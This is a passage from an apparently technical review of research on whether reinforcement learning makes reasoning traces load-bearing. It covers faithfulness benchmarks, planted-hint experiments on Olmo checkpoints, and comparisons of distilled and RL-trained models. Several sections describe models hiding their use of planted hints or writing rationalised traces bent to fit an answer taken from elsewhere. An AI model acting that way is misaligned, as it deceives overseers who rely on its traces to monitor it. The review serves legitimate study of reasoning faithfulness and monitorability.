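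The effect may also be weaker in pretrained models. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on loop-free mazes, and it solved at least 98% of similar mazes whether it was trained on correct logs, swapped logs or paths alone. On mazes with longer corridors, only correct logs gave an advantage over paths alone. The model solved 99.3% after training on correct logs, 76.6% after swapped logs and 78.2% after paths alone. On cave-like mazes, training on paths alone worked best, and the model solved 61.5%, compared with 53.4% for correct logs and 38.1% for swapped logs. They consider the results largely consistent with their main finding, because even the model trained on swapped logs far outperformed the original model on most of the tests. They did not apply RL to Qwen3-8B.

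### A cold start that did harm

Training a model to imitate reasoning traces can also make it worse. In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and video as well as text, to answer questions about videos. In early experiments, they fine-tuned it on Video-R1-CoT, a public dataset of reasoning traces about videos, and it performed worse than the original model, so they skipped the cold start and applied RL directly. They also note that good traces about video are expensive to collect and often noisy.

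Their tests of earlier video models suggest another reason. They took three models that other groups had trained with RL from Qwen2.5-VL and compared each model's accuracy with and without a reasoning trace. On VideoMME, a general test of video understanding, all three did slightly worse with a trace, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. On VideoMMMU, where questions more often require several steps of deduction, a trace helped by 1.0 to 3.4 points. For most of the general questions, the hard part is seeing what happens in the video, and there is little left to work out after that. An imitated trace then mainly adds opportunities for mistakes.

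On a test that asks when an event occurs in a video, Video-R1, from the project that released the traces, scored 42.0 when it answered directly and 34.9 when it wrote a trace. The original Qwen2.5-VL scored 52.9 without a trace. Video-R1's lower score with a trace suggests that the trace made its answers worse. A load-bearing trace can therefore be a disadvantage, and an outcome reward favors weakening a model's dependence on a trace that misleads it. We can't tell from these scores how much of the harm came from the imitated traces and how much from the rest of Video-R1's training.

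Liu and colleagues built a model around this finding. It answers, reasons, then answers again, and RL rewards both answers. In use, the model stops after the first answer if its confidence in that answer is high enough, which cuts the average response from 149 tokens to 44. It reasons on 25% of questions in a mostly perceptual test and 51% in VideoMMMU.

### Steps, habits or format

Two of these experiments kept the format of the reasoning traces but not their content, and they got opposite results. Placeholder traces left Llama at about 30–35% on Countdown, while logs from the wrong maze took a small transformer to 99.5%. The most likely reason is that the maze models had already learned to solve most mazes from the 500,000 correct paths in their cold start, so RL could improve that ability regardless of what the traces contained. Llama's priming set was far too small to teach it to solve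 Countdown directly, so RL could help only if some of its samples searched in a useful way. That required the reasoning habits missing from the placeholder traces.

Habits thus seem to carry over more reliably than anything else a model imitates when it can't yet answer without working. RL keeps the habits that lead to more correct answers and lets others fade. The exact steps matter less for accuracy, since wrong final answers and moderate corruption did little damage. They matter more for whether the answer depends on the trace's content. An answer can't draw facts about a maze from a trace that doesn't contain them, so a model that learned to write irrelevant logs can become very accurate without ever writing a trace that a reader could follow to the answer.

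The chess runs show that a cold start can also train a model to answer well without a trace, and RL may then build on that skill instead. The best-move and best-line models wrote traces of nearly the same quality before RL, but only one of them maintained that quality afterwards. To predict how RL will change a model's traces, developers would have to examine everything the model learns from its fine-tuning data, including from examples that contain no reasoning.

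## The same model before and after reinforcement learning

The experiments so far mostly trained models on single tasks, such as chess or mazes. Some developers also release checkpoints of general-purpose models, which are copies of the weights saved after successive stages of training. Checkpoints from one family share an architecture and nearly the same pretraining, so researchers can run the same test on a model before and after reinforcement learning. However, they can't control what else the developer did between the two checkpoints.

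### Flawed reasoning placed in the trace

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) is a benchmark of 7,186 questions on programming, mathematics, logic, tables, medical abstracts, law and paper review. For each question, OpenAI's o3 wrote flawed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. The model under test first answers normally. In a second run, the experimenters insert the flawed reasoning right after the opening think tag, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. This is counterfactual insertion, except that the whole argument is wrong and comes before anything the model writes itself.

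o3 then reads each part of both outputs and records its stance, the answer which that part supports. An output has stance consistency if each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or else points out what was wrong there. In the second run, the inserted reasoning counts as the first part.

The other condition is causal influence. Let $S$ be the stance of a piece of text, $t$ and $a$ the trace and answer from the normal run, $f$ the flawed reasoning, and $t'$ and $a'$ the trace and answer that the model writes after it. The inserted reasoning has causal influence if

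$$S(t') \neq S(t) \quad \text{or} \quad S(a') \neq S(a).$$

A case passes if both outputs are consistent and the insertion has causal influence. Han and colleagues call the share of cases that pass "reasoning faithfulness". They count only cases where $S(f) \neq S(t)$, because an unchanged answer is uninformative when the flawed reasoning supports the answer the model already favoured. Coverage is the share of questions that meet this requirement.

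In one passing case, the problem is to count the commutative groups with 16 elements in which x + x + x + x = 0 for every element x. The right answer is three. The inserted reasoning wrongly rejects one of these groups because x + x is already 0 for every element in it. A distilled 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 repeats this argument in its explanation and answers two. The response passes because both the explanation and the answer follow the inserted error.

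In one case, a woman bids $100 for a piano at an auction "without reserve", and the seller withdraws it. According to the inserted reasoning, she has no claim because a bid is only an offer, which the seller may refuse. The answer from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is also that she has no claim, but it uses a neighbouring option, that the seller may withdraw goods until he announces the sale. The response fails because it doesn't identify what was wrong with the first argument. Han and colleagues label this a "silent correction", but the new answer is wrong too, since the seller at such an auction can't withdraw an item once someone has bid on it.

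They ran the test on variants of two models, MiMo-7B from the Chinese company Xiaomi and Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit.

| Training | MiMo-7B pass rate | MiMo-7B coverage | Olmo-3-7B pass rate | Olmo-3-7B coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33% | 69% | 65.87% | 42% |
| SFT only | 60.05% | 74% | 61.38% | 70% |
| RL only | 58.74% | 54% | – | – |
| SFT, then RL | 46.32% | 72% | 50.93% | 73% |

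Adding RL after SFT lowered the pass rate by 13.7 points in MiMo and 10.5 in Olmo. The final MiMo figure is based on 5,147 cases, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a drop this large. With RL but no cold start, MiMo's pass rate stayed about the same as the base model's.

Han and colleagues conclude that RL on top of SFT can make reasoning less faithful. They attribute this to SFT rewarding a coherent trace token by token, while RL mostly rewards the format and the final answer. At first sight, their conclusion supports the entrenchment hypothesis.

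They also scored outputs with a published reward for visible reasoning steps. Inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average (0.67) than consistent ones (0.63), but two of the four models in this check showed the opposite pattern, and all four were distilled models with no RL of their own. The check therefore provides little evidence about what RL does to a trace.

### When catching the error counts as failure

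A model that catches the planted error usually fails the test. In one example from Han and colleagues, an Nvidia model originally answers a geometry question with a shortest distance of 4. The inserted reasoning gives 16. The model then writes that the answer should be the distance, not its square, and returns to 4. Its output is consistent because it identifies the flaw. But its reasoning and answer both match the original run, so the insertion has no causal influence by the formula, and the case fails.

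Any case that fails only on causal influence is an open correction. Without causal influence, the new trace supports the original answer, so $S(t') = S(t)$. Cases count only if $S(f) \neq S(t)$, so the model has moved away from the flawed reasoning, and its output can be consistent only if it pointed out the flaw. A model that silently returns to its original answer fails on both causal influence and consistency.

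This matters most in mathematics, where most questions have no answer options. For those questions, the stance is either "correct" or "incorrect". The flawed reasoning is always incorrect, so a case counts only if the model's own reasoning was correct or undecided. A model that solved all these problems and caught every planted error would score zero on them. MiMo passed 33.5% of its mathematics cases after RL alone and 7.1% after SFT and RL.

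Han and colleagues break down the failures of these two versions of MiMo in their appendices, but not those of the base and SFT-only versions or of Olmo. Multiplying each share of failures by the model's failure rate gives the following shares of all cases.

| Outcome | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 58.7% | 46.3% |
| Original output inconsistent | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Output after insertion inconsistent | 21.5% | 15.5% |
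| No causal influence | 15.8% | 37.2% |
| Other | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Across the twelve models in the main evaluation, inconsistency after the inserted error was the most common cause of failure. But in the MiMo version with both stages, 69% of failures were for lack of causal influence, meaning that the inserted error changed neither the stance of the reasoning nor the answer. Han and colleagues suggest that this model's reasoning may have changed without the answer following. Their formula rules that out, because it counts a change in the reasoning alone as causal influence.

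The version with both stages also had fewer inconsistent outputs than the RL-only version. After an insertion, 78% of its inconsistencies occurred where the model's own text took over from the inserted text, compared with 52% for RL alone. Inconsistencies between its own reasoning and its answer were less common. Its responses to mathematics questions after an insertion averaged 807 tokens, compared with 611 for RL alone. The model appears to reject the inserted argument, work the problem out again, and answer accordingly.

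A model that corrects the inserted reasoning could still know the answer from the question and write the correction to match. Counterfactual insertion can't distinguish this from a correction that produces the answer unless the experimenters also test the new reasoning, for example by cutting it short. The published shares also don't separate open corrections from silent ones. They add up to one, although a silent return to the original answer meets neither condition, so it is unclear how the experimenters counted such cases.

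Differences in coverage explain some of the gap between the two MiMo versions. The overall score weights each subject by the number of cases that count, and the version with both stages had many more of these in mathematics, where its score was lowest. If every subject had equal weight, the gap would shrink from 12.4 points to 9.3. Coverage barely changed between SFT and the final model in either family, so it probably doesn't explain the main result. Olmo's base model is hard to compare with the rest because only 42% of its questions counted.

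Two details of the method add uncertainty. Han and colleagues generated text from every model outside the Qwen family with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. This could disturb a long derivation that has to reuse the same numbers. The flawed arguments also varied in quality. Human reviewers accepted all the samples they checked in law and medicine, but only 15 of 20 in mathematics and 13 of 20 in programming. Poor arguments are easier to reject, which may partly explain the low scores in mathematics and programming.

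### Preference training between the two stages

The Olmo column has a further problem because the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, went through direct preference optimization (DPO) between SFT and RLVR, according to the Allen Institute's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. When the responses include traces, DPO acts directly on the wording of the trace, which an outcome reward doesn't do.

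Han and colleagues label the final Olmo model "SFT+RL" and don't mention DPO or name the exact checkpoint. Olmo's Think branch and its Instruct branch, which replies without think tags, both went through DPO between SFT and RL, so the fall from 61.38% to 50.93% covers DPO and RL together, whichever branch the benchmark used. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that SFT for the 7B Think model used about 2.3 million traces from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and that DPO used about 200,000 pairs.

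The Allen Institute also released RL-Zero models, which it trained with RL directly from the base model. Testing them would fill the empty cell in the table and show whether Olmo, like MiMo, keeps its score when RL starts without imitated traces.

### Planted hints at four Olmo checkpoints

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested the 32B version of Olmo 3 after each of four training stages: pretraining, Think's SFT, DPO and RLVR. The prompt contained a block of "question metadata" with a wrong answer planted as a hint and a made-up success rate. The researchers chose 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, that all four checkpoints could usually answer without the hint. They sampled 20 outputs per question from each checkpoint.

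They counted how often the model switched to the planted answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Concealment is the share of hint-following outputs whose trace didn't acknowledge the hint, corrected for how often the model picks that option anyway. They also forced the model to answer without a trace. The last three columns of the table are net of the rate at which the model chose the same wrong option with no hint in the prompt.

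| Checkpoint | Followed the hint | Concealment among followers | Net following with a trace | Net following without a trace | Effect of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| SFT | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| DPO | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.09 | +0.02 |
| RLVR | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −0.13 |

The pretrained model's high concealment rate means little. Dhoot, who first described the experiment in a LessWrong forum post, found that 85% of the model's concealing outputs were long, repetitive text that never engaged with the metadata. Most of the others had an empty trace or gave the answer first.

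After SFT, the model followed hints most often but was also the most open about it. In about half of the outputs that Dhoot describes, it worked out the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the metadata, and gave the hinted answer anyway. After DPO, the model no longer expressed this doubt. Instead, it changed a constant or a sign midway, or reinterpreted the question, so that its derivation ended at the hinted answer. Such a derivation looks load-bearing to a reader, but the model probably adjusted it to fit an answer it took from the hint.

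RLVR made the model follow hints less often. Concealment also fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The model's traces often cited the success rate in the metadata instead of the planted answer. Claude estimated how common these patterns were, and Dhoot reports that the estimates agreed with manual inspection.

The measured rate of concealment after RLVR depends heavily on what counts as disclosure. The trace still named the metadata in 48% of the outputs classed as concealing after SFT, 57% after DPO and 76% after RLVR. If only outputs that never named the metadata counted as concealing, they would make up roughly 22%, 25% and 12% of followers at the three stages, and RLVR would have roughly halved concealment. The judge's instructions list mentioning the metadata as an example of disclosure, so a stricter reading of them could have changed the main result.

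The cases where the model follows a hint also differ between checkpoints. If RL mainly taught the model to resist hints it would otherwise have followed and acknowledged, the acknowledgment rate would be lower among the cases where it still follows them, even if the model had become no less likely to acknowledge the hint in any one case.

### The effect of the trace on hint-following

The last column gives more direct evidence of whether the answer depends on the trace. Writing a trace made the model less likely to take the planted answer, by 11 points after SFT and 13 points after RLVR. After DPO, it made almost no difference. Dhoot and colleagues attribute this to the DPO model using its trace to justify the hint.

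But the two columns before it show that, between SFT and DPO, hint-following fell by 8 points with a trace and by 21 points without one. This suggests that the effect of the trace disappeared mainly because the model had become much less likely to follow the hint when it answered immediately. The DPO model may well rationalise in the outputs where it follows the hint, but its trace didn't lead it to follow hints more often than the SFT model did.

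RLVR then changed the numbers in the opposite direction. Following without a trace rose from 9% to 19%, and following with a trace fell from 11% to 7%. The trace mattered more to the answer after RL than just before it, as the repair hypothesis predicts. But most of the change came from worse answers without a trace. RLVR had trained this model to think before answering, so a forced immediate answer may have been less familiar, and a letter in the prompt is easy to copy. The effect of the trace was almost the same as at the SFT checkpoint.

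This is a case study of one model lineage with one simple kind of hint, and it relies on a language model as judge. After RLVR, only about 200 of the 2,000 outputs followed the hint, and many of them may come from the same few questions. A smaller run on 60 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, showed changes in the same direction but had wider error bars. Dhoot and colleagues don't claim that these changes between training stages would appear in models other than Olmo.

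### Writing a better trace or using it better

A checkpoint can give better answers with a trace because it writes more useful traces or because it uses them better. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) separated these two explanations by swapping traces between the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The task was to add two numbers of two, four or six digits.

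Each of the three checkpoints answered questions using traces that it or another checkpoint had written. Given the same traces, all three had similar accuracy, but all three did better with traces from the RLVR checkpoint than with traces from the other two. In terms of the gradient split, the last stage mostly changed $p(t \mid q)$, how the model writes traces, and had little effect on $p(a \mid q, t)$, how it answers from them. One would expect this if RL selects among traces that the model can already use.

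A simpler possibility is that the RLVR traces more often state the correct sum at the end. Any checkpoint would then do better by copying that sum, whether or not it uses the steps. Dalton acknowledges that the swap can't show whether a checkpoint calculates the sum or copies it from the trace.

In another test, he blocked the model's attention to one part of a trace and measured how much its predictions for later steps and the answer changed. The model became more sensitive to steps that apply a carry, such as the 1 carried from the tens to the hundreds. But this sensitivity had already risen after DPO, before any RLVR, and DPO brought no comparable gain in accuracy.

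When the RLVR checkpoint had to write its own continuation, blocking the step that uses a carry did no more damage than blocking a random step. Blocking both that step and the step that produces the carry did significantly more damage than blocking a random pair. The model could apparently recover the carry from either place. So a trace can be load-bearing even if no single line is essential, and tests that change one line may miss this.

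The gains in accuracy from writing a trace were modest. Among problems the model finished both with and without one, only the RLVR checkpoint gained significantly, by 6.2 points, and its gain was not significantly larger than the SFT checkpoint's. The Instruct branch is also an awkward test of a cold start, because its SFT begins from the Think SFT checkpoint and then trains on about 2.2 million examples from which the Allen Institute had stripped the reasoning traces.

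### What one can attribute to reinforcement learning

Dhoot and colleagues found that concealment rose from 0.43 after SFT to 0.51 in the final model, and that the whole increase came with DPO. If they had left out the DPO checkpoint, as Han and colleagues did with Olmo-3-7B, RL would have seemed responsible. This doesn't prove that DPO also caused the fall in Olmo's pass rate on the other benchmark, because the two studies used different model sizes and measured different properties. But without a DPO checkpoint, the fall can't count as evidence about RL.

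The MiMo result is stronger if Xiaomi trained the final model directly from the SFT checkpoint, as the labels suggest. In that case, RL after a cold start made MiMo less likely to pass a test that most often requires a model to accept a planted error. Similarly, in the Olmo hint study, RLVR made the model less likely to accept a planted answer when it could reason first. Both models became harder to mislead, but neither result shows that their answers became less dependent on the reasoning they wrote themselves.

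One pair of Olmo checkpoints avoids the problem with DPO because only RL separates them. The Allen Institute gave the finished 32B Think model further RLVR and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much each model's explanations of its own answers help to predict its behaviour. The score rose over post-training as a whole and was highest, at 34.3%, after the extra RLVR. An explanation can help to predict behaviour without being load-bearing, and the pattern may be specific to Olmo 3. Still, the cleanest comparison available gives no sign that RL made the model's explanations less informative. Truncation and counterfactual insertion on the same two checkpoints, with open corrections counted separately, would show whether the model's answers also came to depend more on its traces.

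## Comparisons of distilled and reinforcement-trained models

Few developers release a checkpoint for every training stage, so several groups have compared different finished models. They usually compare distilled models, which only imitated another model's traces, with reasoning models that went through RL. If RL makes imitated reasoning load-bearing, the answers of RL-trained models should depend more on their traces than those of distilled models do. Published results conflict, largely because researchers use questions of different difficulty and define dependence differently.

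### How often the trace changes the answer

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) made each model answer before writing anything, then let it write its trace. After every step, they measured the probability the model gave to the answer it would eventually choose. This is a truncation test with a cut at each step. The multiple-choice questions covered everyday knowledge, law-school admission tests, short stories that require deduction, and graduate-level science.

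The three distilled models, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, changed their first answer in 65% of cases. Two RL-trained models from Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, did so in 24% of cases, and three ordinary instruction-tuned models in 25%.

The confidence curves showed a similar split. In distilled models, confidence in the final answer rose clearly over the trace, often with a sharp jump at the last step. In instruction-tuned models, it barely changed except on hard science questions. Qwen3-32B's curves were also mostly flat, while QwQ-32B's confidence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same. At first sight, these results suggest that imitation alone produced load-bearing traces, while RL produced traces that did not affect the answer.

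Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the late jump in confidence means the model needed the whole trace. But confidence also jumps late if a model copies its answer from the last line and ignores the rest. CIR has the same problem.

On average across the nine test sets, the RL-trained and instruction-tuned models both changed about a quarter of their answers after writing a trace, but the RL-trained models' changes were more often corrections. Writing a trace raised accuracy by about 14 points in the RL-trained models and by less than one point in the instruction-tuned ones. The rate of change therefore doesn't show how much a trace improves accuracy.

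### Easy and hard questions

The table below compares the three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Each cell gives accuracy without a trace and then with one.

| Questions | Distilled (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) | Qwen3-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 19% → 86% | 85% → 84% | 84% → 87% |
| Yes-or-no questions that combine facts | 47% → 78% | 71% → 78% | 73% → 81% |
| Stories: assigning people to teams | 22% → 89% | 55% → 72% | 61% → 75% |
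| Stories: murder mysteries | 61% → 69% | 61% → 66% | 65% → 71% |
| Stories: where objects are | 53% → 54% | 47% → 54% | 46% → 50% |
| Law-school test: logic puzzles | 37% → 80% | 32% → 89% | 40% → 93% |
| Law-school test: arguments | 79% → 85% | 85% → 91% | 86% → 92% |
| Law-school test: reading | 86% → 86% | 86% → 89% | 85% → 90% |
| Graduate-level science | 38% → 61% | 42% → 63% | 40% → 64% |

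On everyday knowledge, Qwen3-32B does as well without a trace as with one, so its traces look decorative. On the logic puzzles, its accuracy rises from 32% without a trace to 89% with one, so its answers to at least 57% of the puzzles must have changed from wrong to right. The model's training is the same in both rows. The average of 24% combines questions the model can answer immediately with questions it can't.

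A model can depend completely on its trace and still have a low rate of change. Suppose two models always take their final answer from the trace, and the trace is always right. If one model already answers 85% of questions correctly without a trace, the trace will change its answer on the other 15%. If the second model answers only 20% correctly, the trace will change its answer on 80%. Judged by the rate of change, the second model would look more than five times as dependent as the first, even though both depend on their traces equally.

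This seems to explain most of the gap between the distilled model and the other two. On six of the nine test sets, all three models have similar accuracy without a trace, and the trace adds 13.5 points on average for the distilled model and about 16 for the RL-trained ones. On the other three sets, the distilled model without a trace does no better than guessing. The trace raises its accuracy by 55 points, compared with about 8 for the RL-trained models.

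The distilled model probably has the knowledge it needs for the everyday questions, since an instruction-tuned model built on the same base model answers 87% of them correctly without a trace. The distilled model may have lost the ability to answer immediately, because most of its fine-tuning examples put a long trace first. But it scores 86% on the reading questions without a trace, so this explanation is incomplete. It is also unclear whether the model needs the content of the trace or only some text before the answer.

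Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted wrong answers in the prompt. In the two smaller distilled models, confidence in the planted answer often rose during traces that never mentioned using it. In the RL-trained models, confidence in the planted answer was high from the start, even when the trace included an acknowledgment of using it. Whether a trace disclosed the use of the planted answer was therefore not a reliable sign of whether the model's final answer depended on the trace.

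To separate the effects of difficulty and training, experimenters need a task whose difficulty they can set. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses one in which the model combines a list of moves and names the result from 60 possibilities. A random guess is right one time in 60, and experimenters can make the task harder by lengthening the list. The experiments cover Qwen3 models of four sizes. Some of the RL runs replace the check on the answer with a random bit, which can separate the effect of rewarding correct answers from the effect of running RL at all.

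### Misleading cues and stored answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, reached the opposite conclusion to Lewis-Lim's team. They interfered separately with reasoning and with retrieval from memory to test which one produces a model's answer.

To interfere with reasoning, the researchers added a misleading cue to the model's trace, such as a remark that a reliable expert suggests answer B, and let the model continue. To interfere with memory, they fine-tuned the model to associate a particular question with a wrong answer, then asked the question normally. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. The table shows how often each method succeeded on 400 open-ended questions.

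| Model | Label in the study | Switched to the cue's answer | Gave the stored wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 56.3% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 64.2% | 29.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | RL-trained | 35.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-trained | 17.9% | 14.5% |

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. They conclude that distilled models rely more on retrieval and are less confident in their own reasoning, whereas RL-trained models rely mainly on reasoning.

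This conclusion is weaker because the study counts some models that were trained to imitate other models as RL-trained. Alibaba made its smaller Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-8B, mainly by distillation from larger ones, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with SFT on traces from o3-mini. Part of the comparison is therefore between models that imitated different teachers.

The cue test is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat resistance to the cue as a sign of reasoning, while the benchmark of Han and colleagues counts it as a failure. A model may ignore the expert's supposed opinion because its answer depends on the derivation in its trace, or because it had chosen an answer before it wrote the trace.

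Stored answers are more informative because a model can override them by working through the question. When models had to answer immediately, the fine-tuning succeeded 87.5% to 97.5% of the time, depending on the subject. But Wang and colleagues don't report these rates by model, so the distilled models may have absorbed the wrong answers more thoroughly than the reinforcement-trained ones.

Distilled models were also more likely to write a trace that supported the stored answer. Before the fine-tuning, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B correctly placed the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, in the mitochondrial matrix. Afterwards it wrote a long trace that placed the cycle between the two mitochondrial membranes, and chose that option. Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation. But the false memory could equally have corrupted the trace, and the model could then have taken its answer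 from the trace. In that case the trace would be load-bearing, even though it was wrong.

### Reinforcement learning on top of distillation

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that better tests whether RL repairs imitated reasoning. They trained two distilled models further with GRPO on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions, so the two versions of each model differ only in this RL. They then planted two different, competing wrong answers, one in the reasoning trace and one in the model's memory.

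| Model | Followed the cue, before and after RL | Gave the stored answer, before and after RL | Gave neither, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.8% → 25.9% | 38.1% → 26.2% | 24.1% → 47.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.2% → 35.6% | 5.9% → 23.1% | 17.9% → 41.3% |

Both models became much harder to mislead after RL. The Llama model resisted the cue and the stored answer about equally well, but the Qwen model gave the stored answer four times as often as before. Part of this rise is mechanical, because before RL the Qwen model followed the cue so often that it had little opportunity to give the stored answer. Still, among the cases where it didn't follow the cue, the stored answer's share rose from 25% to 36%, so RL may have increased its reliance on memory. In the Llama model, the same share fell from 61% to 35%, so RL reduced its reliance on memory.

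The researchers share the worry behind the entrenchment hypothesis, that RL also rewards retrieved answers that come with invented traces. Their method, FARL, alternates GRPO with a step that makes the model forget the stored link from question to answer. In the Llama model, this lowered the two rates further, to 19.7% and 23.4%, and raised accuracy on the training subject from 86.9% to 89.1%. The improvements over ordinary RL are small, but they suggest that some of its reward was going to retrieved answers.

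### A causal graph of the answer

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, represent each model on each task as a graph with possible arrows to the answer from the instruction, the trace, and the visible working that a reasoning model writes after its trace. To test for an arrow, they change one of these parts, hold the others fixed, and check whether accuracy falls by a statistically significant amount. They replace the trace or the working with randomised reasoning, and they change the instruction by adding a line in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

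In their ideal graph, the answer depends on the reasoning but not on the user's suggestion. If the answer depends only on the suggestion, they infer that the model is explaining an answer it already has. If it depends on neither, they infer that the model has memorised the answer. They tested each model on six mathematics and logic tasks and obtained the following counts.

| Models | Ideal | Reasoning and suggestion both matter | Only the suggestion matters | Neither matters |
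|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models without a separate trace | 9 of 30 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Three distilled models | 9 of 18 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | 10 of 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves causal structure and distillation doesn't, because RL-trained models have the ideal graph on 83% of tasks and distilled models on 50%. But whether an answer depends on the reasoning is a separate question from whether it also depends on the user's suggestion. Adding the first two columns shows that reasoning affected the answer in 17 of 18 cases for distilled models and 11 of 12 for RL-trained ones. The two groups are practically the same on this measure, but differ in how easily a user's wrong suggestion sways them.

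Even that difference can be small. The suggestion made the 32B distilled model lose an average of 2.5% of the accuracy it could have lost. This was enough to make the arrow significant on three tasks and exclude them from the ideal group. R1 has the ideal graph on a logic test where the loss from randomising its working was only 8.3%.

Fu and colleagues' results for R1 are more informative about its visible working than about its trace. Randomising the trace had no significant effect on any of the six tasks, while randomising the working reduced performance by up to 72.1%, on nine-digit addition. R1 may still depend on its trace. The working usually repeats the solution, and the researchers held it fixed when they changed the trace, so the solution was still available to the model. The trace may have determined the content of the working. Testing this would require changing the trace and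 letting the model write its working again.

They also trained 3B models with GRPO on mathematics problems. Starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 2,000 training steps raised the number of ideal graphs from one to four out of six, but the average effect of randomising the reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The three new ideal graphs appeared because the user's suggestion stopped having a significant effect on three tasks. Here too, RL made the model harder to mislead without making its answers depend more on its reasoning.

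The result was different when RL started from the base model, which had no SFT. The average effect of randomising the reasoning rose from 41% to 65%, mostly because of arithmetic, and on addition it rose from 5% to 98%. RL can therefore make answers depend strongly on reasoning where they previously depended on it little, at least on tasks like long addition that are hard to do in one step. The instruction-tuned model's answers already depended on its reasoning, which left less for RL to add.

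### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked each model to think step by step, split its reply into sentences, and asked for the answer again with one sentence removed. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences from which the model gives its original answer when it sees only that sentence and the question. The overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

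| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | School mathematics: necessity | School mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
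| Grok 4 Fast, non-reasoning | 7.2% | 89.7% | 6.5% | 40.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that RL training determines whether models use their reasoning. According to them, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were trained with RL and use their reasoning, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produce thinking tokens without RL training and mostly don't use them.

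These labels are wrong or unsupported. The two models that the study calls DeepSeek-R1 are distilled models, which DeepSeek trained with SFT only. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that xAI hadn't told them how it trained Grok's reasoning mode and that they classified it by its behaviour, which makes the argument circular. xAI advertised the scale of Grok 4's reinforcement learning, and it says the two modes of Grok 4 Fast use the same weights with different prompts. Google also trained the thinking in Gemini 2.5 with RL. With these corrections, distilled models score near the top, and RL-trained models score at both the top and the bottom.

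The o4-mini result is doubtful too. OpenAI doesn't reveal this model's trace, so the test could only remove sentences from its visible reply. The sufficiency figure is also implausibly low. Shown a film review and one sentence about it, o4-mini repeated its earlier verdict only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between the two possible verdicts would match it half the time. The program probably found no verdict in most of these replies and counted each as a changed answer. The same error would push the necessity figure up towards 88%.

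Basu and Chakraborty found and fixed an error of this kind elsewhere, on a task that sorts news stories by topic. Their first program for reading the answers gave Claude Opus 27% accuracy and 73% necessity. After the correction, the figures were 86% accuracy and 3.5% necessity.

Low necessity is also ambiguous, because the experimenters show the model the question again with the remaining sentences, so it can work out the answer a second time. When Han and colleagues tried to insert reasoning into closed models over several turns of conversation, the models often treated it as something the user had written. A model that treats its own steps this way may not use them as it would use its own trace.

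The study rejects redundant reasoning as an explanation for a low necessity score, but its argument reverses an inequality. It argues that a model with $k$ independent routes to its answer can have a necessity of at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which it considers absurd. That bound implies at most 1,000 routes, because $k$ can be at most 1 divided by the necessity. Two routes are already enough for a necessity of zero, because one still works whenever the other breaks.

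A more useful experiment in the same study tested the same models on different tasks. When invented reviews contained a single clue, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time. When the reviews combined opposing clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, it changed the answer 35% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 8% to 28%. Each model saw only 100 examples per task, but the increases are large and can't come from a difference in training.

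### One trace under several tests

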